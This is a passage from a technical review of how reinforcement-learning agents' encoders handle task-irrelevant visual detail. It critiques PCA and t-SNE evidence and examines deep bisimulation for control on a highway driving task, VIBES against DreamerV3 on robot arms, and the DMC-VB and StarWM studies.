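The network's answers about the hard property depended on components that the plot left out. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network still got the easy property right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They could also flip its answer about the hard property by shifting the code along the matching direction, and this took a smaller shift than flipping its answer about the easy one. When they trained networks on more easy properties, the hard one moved to still later components.

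Lampinen and colleagues' network had to report the hard property, whereas nothing in the vehicle's training rewards recording the obstacle's type. Their result shows that a three-colour map can miss a feature the network depends on, but it doesn't show that the vehicle's encoder has such a feature. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) makes a similar point about brain recordings, where the usual dimensionality-reduction methods keep much of the variance but discard information in many weak yet reliable dimensions.

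Scholz and colleagues could have avoided part of this problem by using networks they had already trained with codes of only 3 numbers. Principal component analysis would rotate those codes without discarding anything. All the maps they present come from codes of 8 numbers.

### A difference that scaling makes vivid

The opposite error arises in the last step. A component can be negative and has no natural upper limit, while a screen's red, green and blue values must be between 0 and 255. Scholz and colleagues say they "interpreted the results as RGB values" but don't give the conversion.

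It is common to stretch each component separately, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 255. Suppose the codes vary in only three directions, with variances of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0025, and the third is again the obstacle's type at ±0.05. Stretching sets blue to 0 at every location near a grey disc and to 255 at every location near a black disc. The map makes the codes for the two types look very different, although type accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variance.

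The same difference nearly disappears if all three components share one scale. If the first component is spread evenly with a variance of 1.0, it covers a range of about 3.5. A difference of 0.1 is then about 7 of the 255 steps of blue, which few people would notice.

If Scholz and colleagues stretched each component separately, even a small difference could have filled a colour channel, so the lack of a visible difference is stronger evidence. But this applies only to the three components in the map.

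Scaling also affects how to read the maps from successive stages of training, in which the difference between upper and lower obstacles fades. Scholz and colleagues seem to have run a separate principal component analysis for each map, though they don't say so. Suppose obstacle type shifts the code by ±0.05 throughout training, which gives it a variance of 0.0025. Early on, the code barely varies with blockage, and the other components have variances of 0.01, 0.006 and 0.002. Type is then the third component and appears in the map. Later the other variances grow to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, so type drops to fourth and disappears from the map. The encoder has learned about blockage without removing any information about type. The fading is still evidence that the difference shrank relative to the rest of the code, but not that it shrank in absolute terms.

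### One map, judged by eye

Scholz and colleagues show one "exemplary" map for the 25 finished networks of Experiment III. Its caption, which repeats the wording of an earlier caption, describes an arena with two obstacles. If the caption is right, the comparison may involve only one disc of each type.

One of the vehicle's 25 networks may not be typical of the other 24. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers performed about equally well, but their intermediate and later layers represented the images in substantially different ways. Likewise, some of the vehicle's networks may have merged the two types while others kept them apart.

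Scholz and colleagues also report no measure of how similar the colours for black and grey are. They expected the colours to match and then judged that the colours did. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey covering biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use such pictures to confirm a hypothesis as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations.

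The driving results cover all 25 networks, but they can't show whether an encoder has discarded the obstacle's type. Suppose d is the distance to an obstacle's edge and t is its type, +1 for black and −1 for grey. One encoder produces the code (d, 0), and the next layer outputs the first number. Another encoder produces (d + t, t), and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first. Both networks output d for every input, so no driving test can distinguish them, even though the second code contains the type in both of its numbers.

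Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom of this kind a network has. For networks with two linear layers, they derive a formula that gives every pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible error. One term in the formula lets irrelevant input into the code, and another cancels its effect on the output. They used this freedom to choose minimum-error weights whose codes, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. They also reshaped the codes of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

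In the linear case, resistance to noise in the weights forces a network to drop irrelevant detail, but low error on new data and resistance to input noise do not. Under weight noise, the expected error is lowest for networks whose codes and output weights are small, and these codes leave out the irrelevant input. Adding noise to the vehicle's weights and driving it again might therefore be more informative than another ordinary run, though the proof doesn't cover its tanh network. Braun and colleagues also note that gradient descent may favour economical solutions without any added noise, so trained networks may keep less irrelevant detail than the formula allows.

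### Pictures made with t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers also inspect codes with t-SNE and UMAP, which arrange points on a plane so that neighbours in the original data stay close together. Unlike principal component analysis, these methods can bend and stretch the data, so they sometimes reveal groups that the leading components miss. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, t-SNE showed the hard property somewhat better than principal component analysis did when there was only one easy property. With enough easy properties, the hard one became difficult to find in the t-SNE plots too.

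A t-SNE picture can't be trusted to show how far apart two groups are. The method gives each point j a weight as a neighbour of point i,

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two codes, σᵢ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts, and the sum runs over all points other than i. It then places the dots so that weights computed from the picture match these as closely as possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance changes nothing. The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels.

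Suppose two codes are 1 unit apart if they belong to the same obstacle type and 2 units apart if they don't. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. Codes of different types are now only 1.5 per cent further apart than codes of the same type, but a t-SNE plot can still show the same two well-separated clusters.

Bergam and colleagues prove that tiny changes to the data can also produce completely different pictures. In one experiment, they destroyed two clear clusters by adding a single point at the centre of the data. They prove that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others, and found that it often draws distant outliers inside the main clusters. This could mislead someone testing an unfamiliar-looking obstacle, because t-SNE might draw it among the familiar ones even if the encoder gave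 it a code unlike any other.

The proofs apply less directly to the vehicle because they use datasets with nearly as many dimensions as points, while a map has many locations and its codes have only 8 numbers. The warning matters more for camera encoders, whose codes may have hundreds of numbers.

Biologists disagree about how much these distortions matter. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the pictures are counterproductive for exploring it. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to exaggerate differences between clusters and to show paths that don't exist in the data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter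 used inadequate measures of quality. They accept that the pictures don't preserve distances, but find that the pictures can still carry useful information about neighbourhoods and classes.

This defence helps only a little with obstacle types. It supports using a picture to suggest that codes group by type, which a researcher can then check by counting neighbours in the full code, but not using it to measure how different the types are, because that difference is a distance. Simpler methods don't solve the problem either. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) reports that standard linear methods also tend to destroy important structure and produce artefacts when they reduce data to two or three dimensions.

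### Swapping the obstacle in place

The more direct check, comparing the full codes for the same place with the disc in each colour, can be developed into a proper measure using the known type of each obstacle. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, introduced a version of principal component analysis that looks for components of brain recordings that reflect known variables, such as the stimulus or the animal's decision. For the vehicle, the variables would be location and obstacle type, but these vary together in Experiment III, so the experimenter first has to separate them.

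In the simulation this is easy. Take a location x with a disc in view, and make three versions of its picture: one with the disc in the black channel, one with the same disc in the grey channel, and one with the disc removed. Call the three codes φ(x, black), φ(x, grey) and φ(x, free), and write ‖·‖ for the length of the difference between two codes. Then compute

T = average over x of ‖φ(x, black) − φ(x, grey)‖,

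B = average over x of ½ ( ‖φ(x, black) − φ(x, free)‖ + ‖φ(x, grey) − φ(x, free)‖ ),

q = T / B.

T is how far the code moves when only the obstacle's type changes, and B is how far it moves when the path changes from blocked to free. The ratio q is 0 if the encoder ignores type, and it can't exceed 2 because the distance between the black and grey codes is at most the sum of their distances from the free code. Averaging T and B separately before dividing keeps the result from being dominated by a few locations where the disc is barely in view and B is close to zero.

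Suppose that changing a disc from black to grey moves the code by 0.10 on average, removing a black disc moves it by 1.9, and removing a grey one moves it by 2.1. Then B = 2.0 and q = 0.10 / 2.0 = 0.05, so changing a disc's colour moves the code a twentieth as far as removing the disc.

A low q doesn't prove that the type is absent. In the example with the hidden fourth component, changing the type also moves the code by 0.10, and a threshold identifies the type every time. A researcher can therefore check whether the shift from black to grey points the same way at every location. If it does, a simple rule can read the type from the code, however small the shift. To find out whether the shift matters to the vehicle, the researcher also has to look at what the transition model does with it.

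Some swapped pictures, such as one with a grey disc beside the top border, would be unlike anything in training, so it would be sensible to leave out locations with a border in view or report them separately.

The researcher should compute q for each of the 25 networks and report all the values. If 24 networks had a q of 0.02 and one had 0.6 (again invented numbers), the average would be only about 0.04, which would hide the one network that had kept the types well apart. Measuring more locations in a single network can't reveal such differences between networks.

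Untrained networks show what q would be without training. Their weights for the black and grey channels are independent random numbers of similar size. If the encoder only added up weighted inputs, a black disc would shift the code by some random amount **b** and a grey disc by an independent amount **g** of similar length. Changing black to grey would shift it by **g** − **b**, which is typically about √2 times as long as either, so q would be about 1.4. The tanh units and the pooling layer will change that figure, so the researcher has to measure it. If untrained networks already had a q of 0.05, the low value after training would not be evidence that the encoder had learned to merge the types.

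The test also needs a positive control, a case in which the type does matter and q ought to be high. One could repeat Experiment III, changing only the grey discs so that they slow the vehicle to half speed while black ones still block it. If q stayed low, either the encoder would not be recording a difference that affects behaviour or the measure would not be detecting it. The low q in the original experiment would then be weak evidence that the encoder keeps only the features that affect behaviour.

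Experiment V offers a rougher control without new training. Scholz and colleagues trained its networks in four arenas with the same layout, one for each kind of obstacle or terrain, so each location exists in four versions that affect the vehicle differently. However, these networks trained for ten times as many epochs at a tenth of the learning rate, so their ratios would not be strictly comparable with those from Experiment III.

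The same calculation works for the green marks if one divides the shift from bare floor to a mark by B. The table gives the expected ratios. The figures for untrained encoders assume that the encoder only adds up weighted inputs.

| Change to the picture | Encoder that keeps only what affects movement | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc to grey disc, both blocking | 0 | About 1.4 |
| Bare floor to green mark | 0 | About 1 |
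| Black disc to grey disc, where grey only slows the vehicle | Clearly above 0 | About 1.4 |

Computing T and B after each epoch would also show what the fading in the maps means. If T falls, the encoder is removing the type from the code. If T stays the same while B grows, it is only adding information about blockage. Retraining the networks, if the originals no longer exist, would take little compute because the encoder and transition model for Experiment III have fewer than 1,800 parameters in total.

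## A highway driver and the wall, car or truck beside it

The loss that trained Scholz and colleagues' encoder did not penalise it for recording an obstacle's colour. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried a loss that does penalise irrelevant detail. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), sets a target distance between the codes of any two images, based on how differently the agent fares after each. If two obstacles affect the agent identically, the target should be zero, whatever they look like. One of their tests used a simulated car that drives along a highway using camera images. They published a picture in which a dark wall, a bright car and a truck beside the road have similar codes.

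### From groups to distances

A bisimulation puts two states either in the same group or in different ones. A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a distance d, which is zero if they belong in the same group and small if they nearly do. Zhang and colleagues start from this definition:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ].

The first term is the difference in reward after action a, and the second is the difference in where the action leads. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another if both are treated as heaps of earth. The distance earth must move between two states is d itself, so the definition is recursive. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and the maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most.

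Nobody can compute this for every pair of camera images and every action. DBC therefore drops the maximum and compares only the actions that the agent took. It also trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes is itself the metric. A second network predicts the next code as a normal distribution, because a simple formula then gives a version of the Wasserstein distance, written W₂. For two images with codes z₁ and z₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, the loss is

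( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )².

Here ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes' 50 corresponding numbers, P̂₁ and P̂₂ are the predicted distributions of the next codes, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99.

Suppose the rewards differ by 0.2 and the predicted next codes are 0.5 apart. The target distance is then 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695. If the current codes are 1.0 apart, the loss is about 0.093 and training moves them closer together. If they are 0.4 apart, the loss is about 0.087 and training moves them further apart. Training treats the target as fixed and changes only the current codes.

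The algorithm takes 128 recorded steps at random, shuffles a copy of them, and compares each step with the one in the same position in the shuffled copy, so nobody has to label which images are equivalent.

### Why equally blocking obstacles are pulled together

Two images might differ only in the colour of a wall beside the car. The agent takes the same action in both and gets the same reward, so the target for the distance between their codes is 0.99 times the distance between the next codes. The wall still has its colour one step later, so if the codes start 1.0 apart, the next codes may be 1.0 apart too, which makes the target 0.99. The same 1 per cent reduction applies to each later pair of images, so the distance can settle only at zero, where multiplying by 0.99 changes nothing. If each round of training brought all the codes to their targets, the distance would fall to 0.37 after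 100 rounds and below 0.01 after 500.

By contrast, the loss magnifies a small but permanent difference in reward a hundredfold. If the colour changed the reward by 0.01 at every step, the distance would settle where d = 0.01 + 0.99d, which gives d = 1.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists exploding and collapsing codes among DBC's weaknesses. Collapse can happen when rewards are rare, since without reward the loss on its own would give every image the same code. This is less likely in the highway task because the car earns a reward for progress at every step. Errors in the agent's value estimates, its predictions of total future reward, also train the encoder and push it to encode good and bad situations differently.

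### Fifty seconds on the highway

Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The car shares a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other moving vehicles, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. Five cameras on the roof, each covering 60 degrees, supply a joint image of 84 by 420 pixels. The reward at each step is

metres of progress − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|,

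with the impulse in newton-seconds and the steering between −1 and 1. At 72 kilometres an hour the car gains 1 point per step. A collision of 3,000 newton-seconds costs only 0.3 points, so crashing hurts the score mainly by stopping the car. Colour, clouds and the position of the sun don't enter the formula at all.

DBC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates directly from images, with no separate loss for the encoder. The comparison included plain SAC and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next code. These are the averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps:

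| Measure | DBC | DeepMDP | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| Distance driven | 179.0 m | 106.7 m | 123.2 m |
| Crash intensity | 2,673 | 1,958 | 4,604 |
| Average steering | 7.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Average braking | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

DBC drove furthest and steered least, but DeepMDP had the gentlest crashes. If "crash intensity" is the impulse in the reward formula, the gap between DBC and DeepMDP changed the reward by about 0.07 points, the same as 7 centimetres of driving, so training barely rewarded either agent for crashing more gently.

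Zhang and colleagues label the first row "successes (100m)" but don't explain the label. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) uses the same driving task and counts an episode as a success if it lasts until the time limit. If Zhang and colleagues use the same definition, three quarters of DBC's episodes ended early.

DBC finished 46.8 per cent above the next best method on the learning curves, but those curves come from only 3 training runs per method. The standard error of DBC's distance, 11.4 metres, seems to measure variation between episodes, and a new set of training runs could differ by more than that. All the driving was on the same highway. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a run in which they repainted the obstacles and left the traffic unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores whether the code ignores colour.

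### Are a wall, a car and a truck equivalent?

The evidence about obstacles is a t-SNE plot of codes from an encoder trained for 10,000 steps, a tenth as many as for the results in the table. Each dot represents one image, and its colour shows the agent's value estimate. Example images are shown for three parts of the plot. In those at the top, something is close to the right side of the agent's car: a dark wall in one, a bright car in another and a truck in a third. The caption calls the difference irrelevant to the task and the states "behaviourally equivalent". In the images on the left, the agent's car has tipped onto its side next to walls that the setting sun has tinted differently. In those on the right, the road is clear under various skies.

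Zhang and colleagues chose these examples, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances. They give no equivalent plot for SAC or DeepMDP, so ordinary training might have put the same three images together. They did make such a comparison for a simulated walking robot, and found that an encoder trained to reconstruct images scattered matching poses, while DBC's encoder kept them close.

Value estimates helped to train the encoder, so the three codes could also be close because the situations are about equally bad. An image with an obstacle on the left would be a useful control. It could have the same value but require the car to steer the other way, so an encoder that records more than value should give it a different code.

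The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asserted the equivalence without computing it, and it is probably false under the full definition. If the driver brakes for two seconds and then steers right, a truck that was there will have driven on and left the lane free, but the car will hit a wall. Two seconds is 40 steps, so with rewards weighted as in the loss, a reward difference of 1 point at that moment still adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the distance between the original states. A car and a truck can differ too, because hitting a heavier vehicle may produce a larger impulse, which the reward penalises slightly.

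One of the paper's own theorems supports the same conclusion. It states that an exact bisimulation code holds information about everything that influences present or future reward. On a highway, this includes whether the object in the next lane is moving. An ideal encoder would therefore ignore the car's brightness and the wall's darkness but record that the car moves.

Merging the wall and the truck may still have been correct for the driver DBC was training, because DBC compares only actions that the agent took. If the agent never tries braking and then moving right, a wall and a truck that keeps pace may look the same in its recorded experience. The same encoding could then be inadequate for a better driver who knows how to pull in behind a truck.

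The overturned car is a more convincing example. If no action can get it moving, its future rewards are the same whatever the colour of the wall, so the states meet the definition.

A simulator allows direct checks of both claims, but Zhang and colleagues report neither check. One can test the colour claim by rendering the same traffic with the obstacle repainted and measuring how much the code changes, as with the black and grey discs. One can test the equivalence claim by running the same sequences of actions beside a wall and beside a truck, then comparing the rewards.

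### Where the loss departs from the metric

Later work found reasons why DBC's loss might fail to merge even equivalent states. According to *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the full metric, which takes a maximum over actions, always gives two observations a distance of zero if they differ only in distractors. The version that follows the agent's own policy doesn't guarantee this, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose the driver can slow down now or later for the same total discounted reward, and it slows down now under clouds but later under a clear sky. Both choices are optimal, but the immediate rewards differ with the weather, so the target distance is above zero and the encoder has to keep information about the sky.

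DBC introduces another error by comparing the rewards of single actions that the policy picked at random, whereas the policy-based metric compares the average rewards in two states. If the policy chooses equally often between an action worth 0 and one worth 1, then comparing that state with itself gives rewards that differ by 1 half the time, so the reward term averages 0.5 when it should be 0. The same error separates the representations of two equivalent obstacles. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) identified this error in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* and proposed using the same random numbers to choose the actions in both states. A state compared with itself then always yields the same action twice and a distance of zero.

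Averaging can also hide differences in behaviour. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states in which the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but through partly different actions. The average reward is 0.5 in both, so the policy-based metric puts them at distance zero even though the agent behaves differently in them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose taking the reward difference for each pair of actions before averaging, and letting training adjust the balance between present rewards and next states. These changes improved performance on simulated robot tasks. However, the new reward term is 0.5 when either state is compared with itself, which is the fault that Bertran and colleagues set out to remove.

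Luo and colleagues found that the released DBC code also differs from the published formula. It replaces the absolute reward difference with a Huber distance, which equals ½x² for any difference x below 1. The reward difference of 0.2 in the worked example would count as only 0.02. If the driving runs used the same code, this would have affected most comparisons, since a car at 72 kilometres an hour earns only 1 point per step. Subtle differences between obstacles would then have had even less influence on the codes than the formula implies.

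### The later record

Bertran and colleagues repeated the highway experiment with the same reward and cameras, using 5 training runs per method and 500,000 steps. Plain SAC scored 168 and DBC 160, with standard deviations of 9 and 7. Their own two corrected methods scored 157 and 148, so the replication showed no advantage over plain SAC for DBC or for their own methods.

They credit small changes to the architecture. The policy and the value estimator now shared one encoder, which processed each recent camera image separately before joining the codes. They think the original network was poorly suited to the task and that DBC's loss had helped compensate for this. They also used larger batches and trained for more than the 100,000 steps used for the 2020 table, and they didn't rerun the old network under the new conditions, so the architecture may not fully explain the result. Still, an agent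 without any bisimulation loss drove about as well as DBC. DBC's advantage in 2020 is therefore poor evidence that discarding irrelevant detail made it a better driver.

Liang and colleagues left DBC out of their own highway comparison because its public code didn't reproduce the standard performance. In their best results, two methods without a bisimulation loss, CURL and DrQ, drove 172.5 and 158.1 metres, close to DBC's original 179.0.

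DBC did even worse on simulated robots in front of moving scenery. Bertran and colleagues added its loss to DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted images, and tested the combination with unfamiliar background videos and a moving camera. Adding the loss lowered the average score from 311 to 132 on catching a ball in a cup, and from 613 to 410 on a reaching task. With their corrected version of the loss, the scores were 735 and 574.

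More recently, Freed and colleagues, including Roberto Calandra, an author of the original DBC paper, reported a mean return for DBC of 68 out of a maximum of 1,000 per task across six such tasks, the lowest in their comparison. The best method, at 701, also builds on bisimulation, so the result counts against DBC's way of learning a metric more than against grouping states by their consequences.

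These scores look surprising because DBC handled background videos much better than its rivals in the 2020 paper, but those videos may have been too easy a test. Luo and colleagues note that the 2020 experiments and much of the later work used grey videos, which they found hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Coloured videos that an agent hadn't seen in training lowered performance far more.

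### What the metric loss adds

DBC's encoder learns from the metric loss and from errors in the value estimates. The released code also trains it to predict rewards and its own next output, as DeepMDP does. If an encoder trained this way ignores the sky, any of these objectives could be the reason.

Luo and colleagues set out to separate them. They tested five methods that learn a metric, along with SAC and DeepMDP, on 34 simulated robot tasks with many kinds of distractor, 370 combinations in all. DBC consistently came last. For a direct look at the codes, they defined a denoising factor,

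(N − P) / (N + P).

P is the average distance between codes for the same robot state with different distractors, and N is the average distance between codes for randomly chosen observations. If P is 0.1 and N is 2.0, the factor is (2.0 − 0.1) / (2.0 + 0.1), or about 0.90. An encoder that ignores distractors scores 1, and one whose codes depend only on distractors scores about 0.

They then trained a separate encoder with the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent so that the metric could not influence the agent's behaviour. This encoder removed some of the distractors. An encoder trained only to predict its own next code removed more, and adding a metric loss to that task generally brought no further gain. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each code to a common mean and spread, made a larger difference. On a task of turning an object with a robot finger, it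 raised DeepMDP's score from 327 to 955 but left DBC's at about 200.

All of these tasks involve robot bodies, mostly learning to move, so a highway with 20 other vehicles might give different results. The denoising factor would work there too if the experimenter has pairs of images known to be equivalent, such as the same traffic under two different skies. Pairing a wall with a truck would be a mistake, because the factor would then penalize the encoder for representing the truck's motion.

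## Robot arms in front of changing scenery

A robot arm fixed to its base doesn't navigate, but its camera also records much that is irrelevant to its task. Freed and colleagues trained simulated arms in front of real indoor scenes and measured how often the arm's code grouped images by room. This quantifies how much irrelevant scenery a code retains, which neither the vehicle study nor the original highway study did.

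### What the training rewards

Freed and colleagues call their method VIBES. Its encoder turns everything the arm has observed and done up to step t into a code zₜ of 50 numbers. A reward model predicts the current reward from the code and the action, and a dynamics model predicts the next code from the same two things. A third network, the adversary, also predicts the next code, but it receives the full history of images and actions. At each step, training tries to raise

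log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) + log [ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | full history before t) ].

Here p stands for the predictions of the reward and dynamics models, and q for those of the adversary. It is called the adversary because training it to predict as well as possible lowers the second term.

The second term falls when the code lacks information needed to predict what happens next. In the Lift Cube task, the arm has to raise a cube above a target height. Suppose the code records the cube's height but not whether the gripper is holding it. When the arm moves up, the dynamics model can't predict whether the cube will follow, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half. The adversary has the earlier images and predicts the right outcome almost with certainty. The second term is then ln ½, or about −0.69, and training can raise it to zero by making the code also record whether the gripper is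 holding the cube.

The room behind the arm stays the same throughout an episode. If the code leaves the room out, so does the next code, and seeing the room doesn't help the adversary predict the next code. If the code includes the room, the dynamics model and the adversary can predict that part of the next code equally well. The second term is zero in either case, and the room doesn't affect the reward, so both codes get the same score. This is why Freed and colleagues rely on the code's limited capacity rather than the objective to remove distractors.

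They limit the capacity by scaling the encoder's output to length 1 and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 50 numbers. Two codes that lie very close together become indistinguishable once the noise has blurred them. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a code can carry at most

50 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 191 bits,

where 0.02 is the average square of each number and 0.0001 is the variance of the noise. This is far less than the 98,304 bits of an uncompressed 64 by 64 colour image. But naming one of the experiment's 88 rooms takes only log₂ 88, or about 6.5 bits. The limit therefore can't force the encoder to drop the room, and it takes a measurement to find out whether it has.

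### Counting neighbours that share a room

The measurement uses Lift Cube and Turn Faucet, in which the arm turns a tap's handle to a target angle. At the start of each 100-step episode, the simulator picks one of the 88 rooms at random and keeps it behind the arm until the end. Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with DreamerV3, a recent version of the Dreamer agent that learns by reconstructing images. They trained each agent six times per task and tested every encoder as follows:

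1. They encoded all the frames of 50 episodes, 5,000 frames in total.
2. For each frame, they found the five frames with the nearest codes, after rescaling each of the code's numbers by its spread. They left out frames from the same episode, which always show the same room and are often nearly identical.
3. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same room as the original frame.

If the code contains no information about the room, a neighbour matches by chance 1 time in 88, or about 1.1 per cent. The table gives the results and the agents' scores. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals over the six training runs.

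| Measure | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the same room, Lift Cube | 8.0 ± 3.3% | 40.9 ± 7.1% |
| Neighbours in the same room, Turn Faucet | 5.6 ± 2.4% | 41.0 ± 7.1% |
| Score, Lift Cube | 562 ± 69 | 607 ± 10 |
| Score, Turn Faucet | 757 ± 76 | 851 ± 70 |
| Learned parameters | 3.3 million | 10.5 million |

DreamerV3's 41 per cent is probably close to the highest result the test allows, which would mean that its dependence on scenery is more than moderate. With 50 episodes and 88 rooms, many frames have no possible match because no other episode has the same room. If the simulator draws the rooms independently, the probability that at least one of the other 49 episodes has the same room is 1 − (87/88)⁴⁹, or about 43 per cent. DreamerV3's code therefore seems to lead to the same room almost every time another episode shares it. On a scale where chance is 0 and this ceiling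 is 100, DreamerV3 scores about 95 on both tasks, while VIBES scores about 16 on Lift Cube and 11 on Turn Faucet.

VIBES retains much less scenery, though still well above chance. The lower ends of its intervals are 4.7 and 3.2 per cent, so its encoder kept some information about the room in both tasks.

The test can also miss scenery that the code contains. Suppose 2 of the code's 50 numbers identify the room and the other 48 describe the arm and the cube. After rescaling, the two room numbers contribute only 4 per cent of the average squared distance between frames. A frame's nearest neighbours can then come from other rooms if the arm's pose in them matches closely enough. A probe could still identify the room from those two numbers, so a low count of neighbours from the same room doesn't show that the code leaves the room out.

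### Good scores with the scenery left in

DreamerV3 scored slightly higher than VIBES on both tasks. The differences may be due to chance (p = 0.25 and 0.11), though Freed and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the methods are equivalent. An agent can evidently have a code organised largely by room and still lift the cube.

Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES works with a third of the parameters partly because it doesn't use capacity on backgrounds. A smaller DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored only 435 on Lift Cube and 105 on Turn Faucet, so DreamerV3 does need its larger size. But they report neither a DreamerV3 of about the same size as VIBES nor a neighbour test on the small one, so it isn't clear that DreamerV3 needs the extra parameters to represent scenery. DreamerV3 also had about twice as many interactions with the simulator, 203,000 against 100,000.

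Keeping the scenery was less risky because training and testing used the same 88 rooms. An agent could learn a slightly different response for each room and never be tested in a new one. In Freed and colleagues' other image benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite, videos play behind a simulated robot whose colour changes, and the camera moves. The test videos are new to the agent, so keeping the scenery is riskier. DreamerV3 averaged 277 on this benchmark, and VIBES averaged 701.

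Part of that gap comes from the training objective. The average fell to 417 when Freed and colleagues kept the VIBES architecture but trained it to reconstruct images, and to 606 when they removed only the adversary. In the arm tasks, two of the six runs without the adversary failed to learn Turn Faucet. This fits the adversary's role of stopping the encoder from dropping what it needs. Freed and colleagues don't report the neighbour test for these variants, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the objective from that of the noisy, limited code.

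### One decoder for the state and one for the image

Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) published recordings of simulated robots in *DMC-VB*, with a million steps in each dataset. Every image comes with the robot's true state, such as its joint angles and velocities. To measure what codes contain, they trained encoders by several methods, froze them, and trained two decoders on each code, one to recover the true state and one to redraw the image. A code that keeps only what the task needs should give a low error for the state and a high error for the image.

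In the walking and running tasks, two encoders showed this pattern. One was trained to imitate the recorded actions, and the other was trained on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action taken between two consecutive images. The images decoded from their codes lacked the background objects and the robot's changing colour. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, had the lowest image error but a high state error.

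The agents' scores were broadly consistent with the decoder results. With the best recordings of a two-legged walker, the agent with the autoencoder scored 932 against a plain background and 294 when the background and camera moved, while the imitation agent scored 948 and 913. On a running task, however, the same imitation method fell from 861 to 329, while a policy given the true state scored 890. The code with the lowest state error of those tested may therefore still lack information the task needs.

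The image decoder's error includes every pixel, so a large background affects it far more than a small goal does. The state decoder's error includes every part of the recorded state, though some parts may not be necessary. Freed and colleagues give an example from Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a goal. They looked at the nearest neighbours of 20 codes and found that some showed the arm and the goal rotated together about the centre. Both positions require the same joint movements, so the code can leave out the absolute angle without affecting the task. Leaving it out would still raise the error of a decoder trained to recover that angle.

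*DMC-VB* also has seven navigation tasks, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a green sphere. The colours and textures of the walls and floors vary, much like the repainted obstacles in the vehicle's arena. Ortiz and colleagues report decoder errors only for walking and running, so the maze results don't show whether the codes contained the wall textures. They judge the mazes by reward, arrivals and speed. Imitation without a separately trained encoder did best. The agent whose encoder had learned to predict its own next code never reached the goal, although its reward, which depended on the remaining distance, often looked reasonable.

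More recently, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, describe a world model that has to reconstruct from its code only the regions selected by an attention module. They placed a moving geometric shape in front of 20 backgrounds and trained a probe to name the background from the code. The probe was right 82.4 per cent of the time with DreamerV3's code and 5.0 per cent of the time with StarWM's, which is chance. Both codes recorded the shape's position accurately when it moved along a predictable path. When the shape jumped to a random position at every step, DreamerV3's code still recorded its position, but StarWM's lost most of that information.

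### Codes that lose the goal

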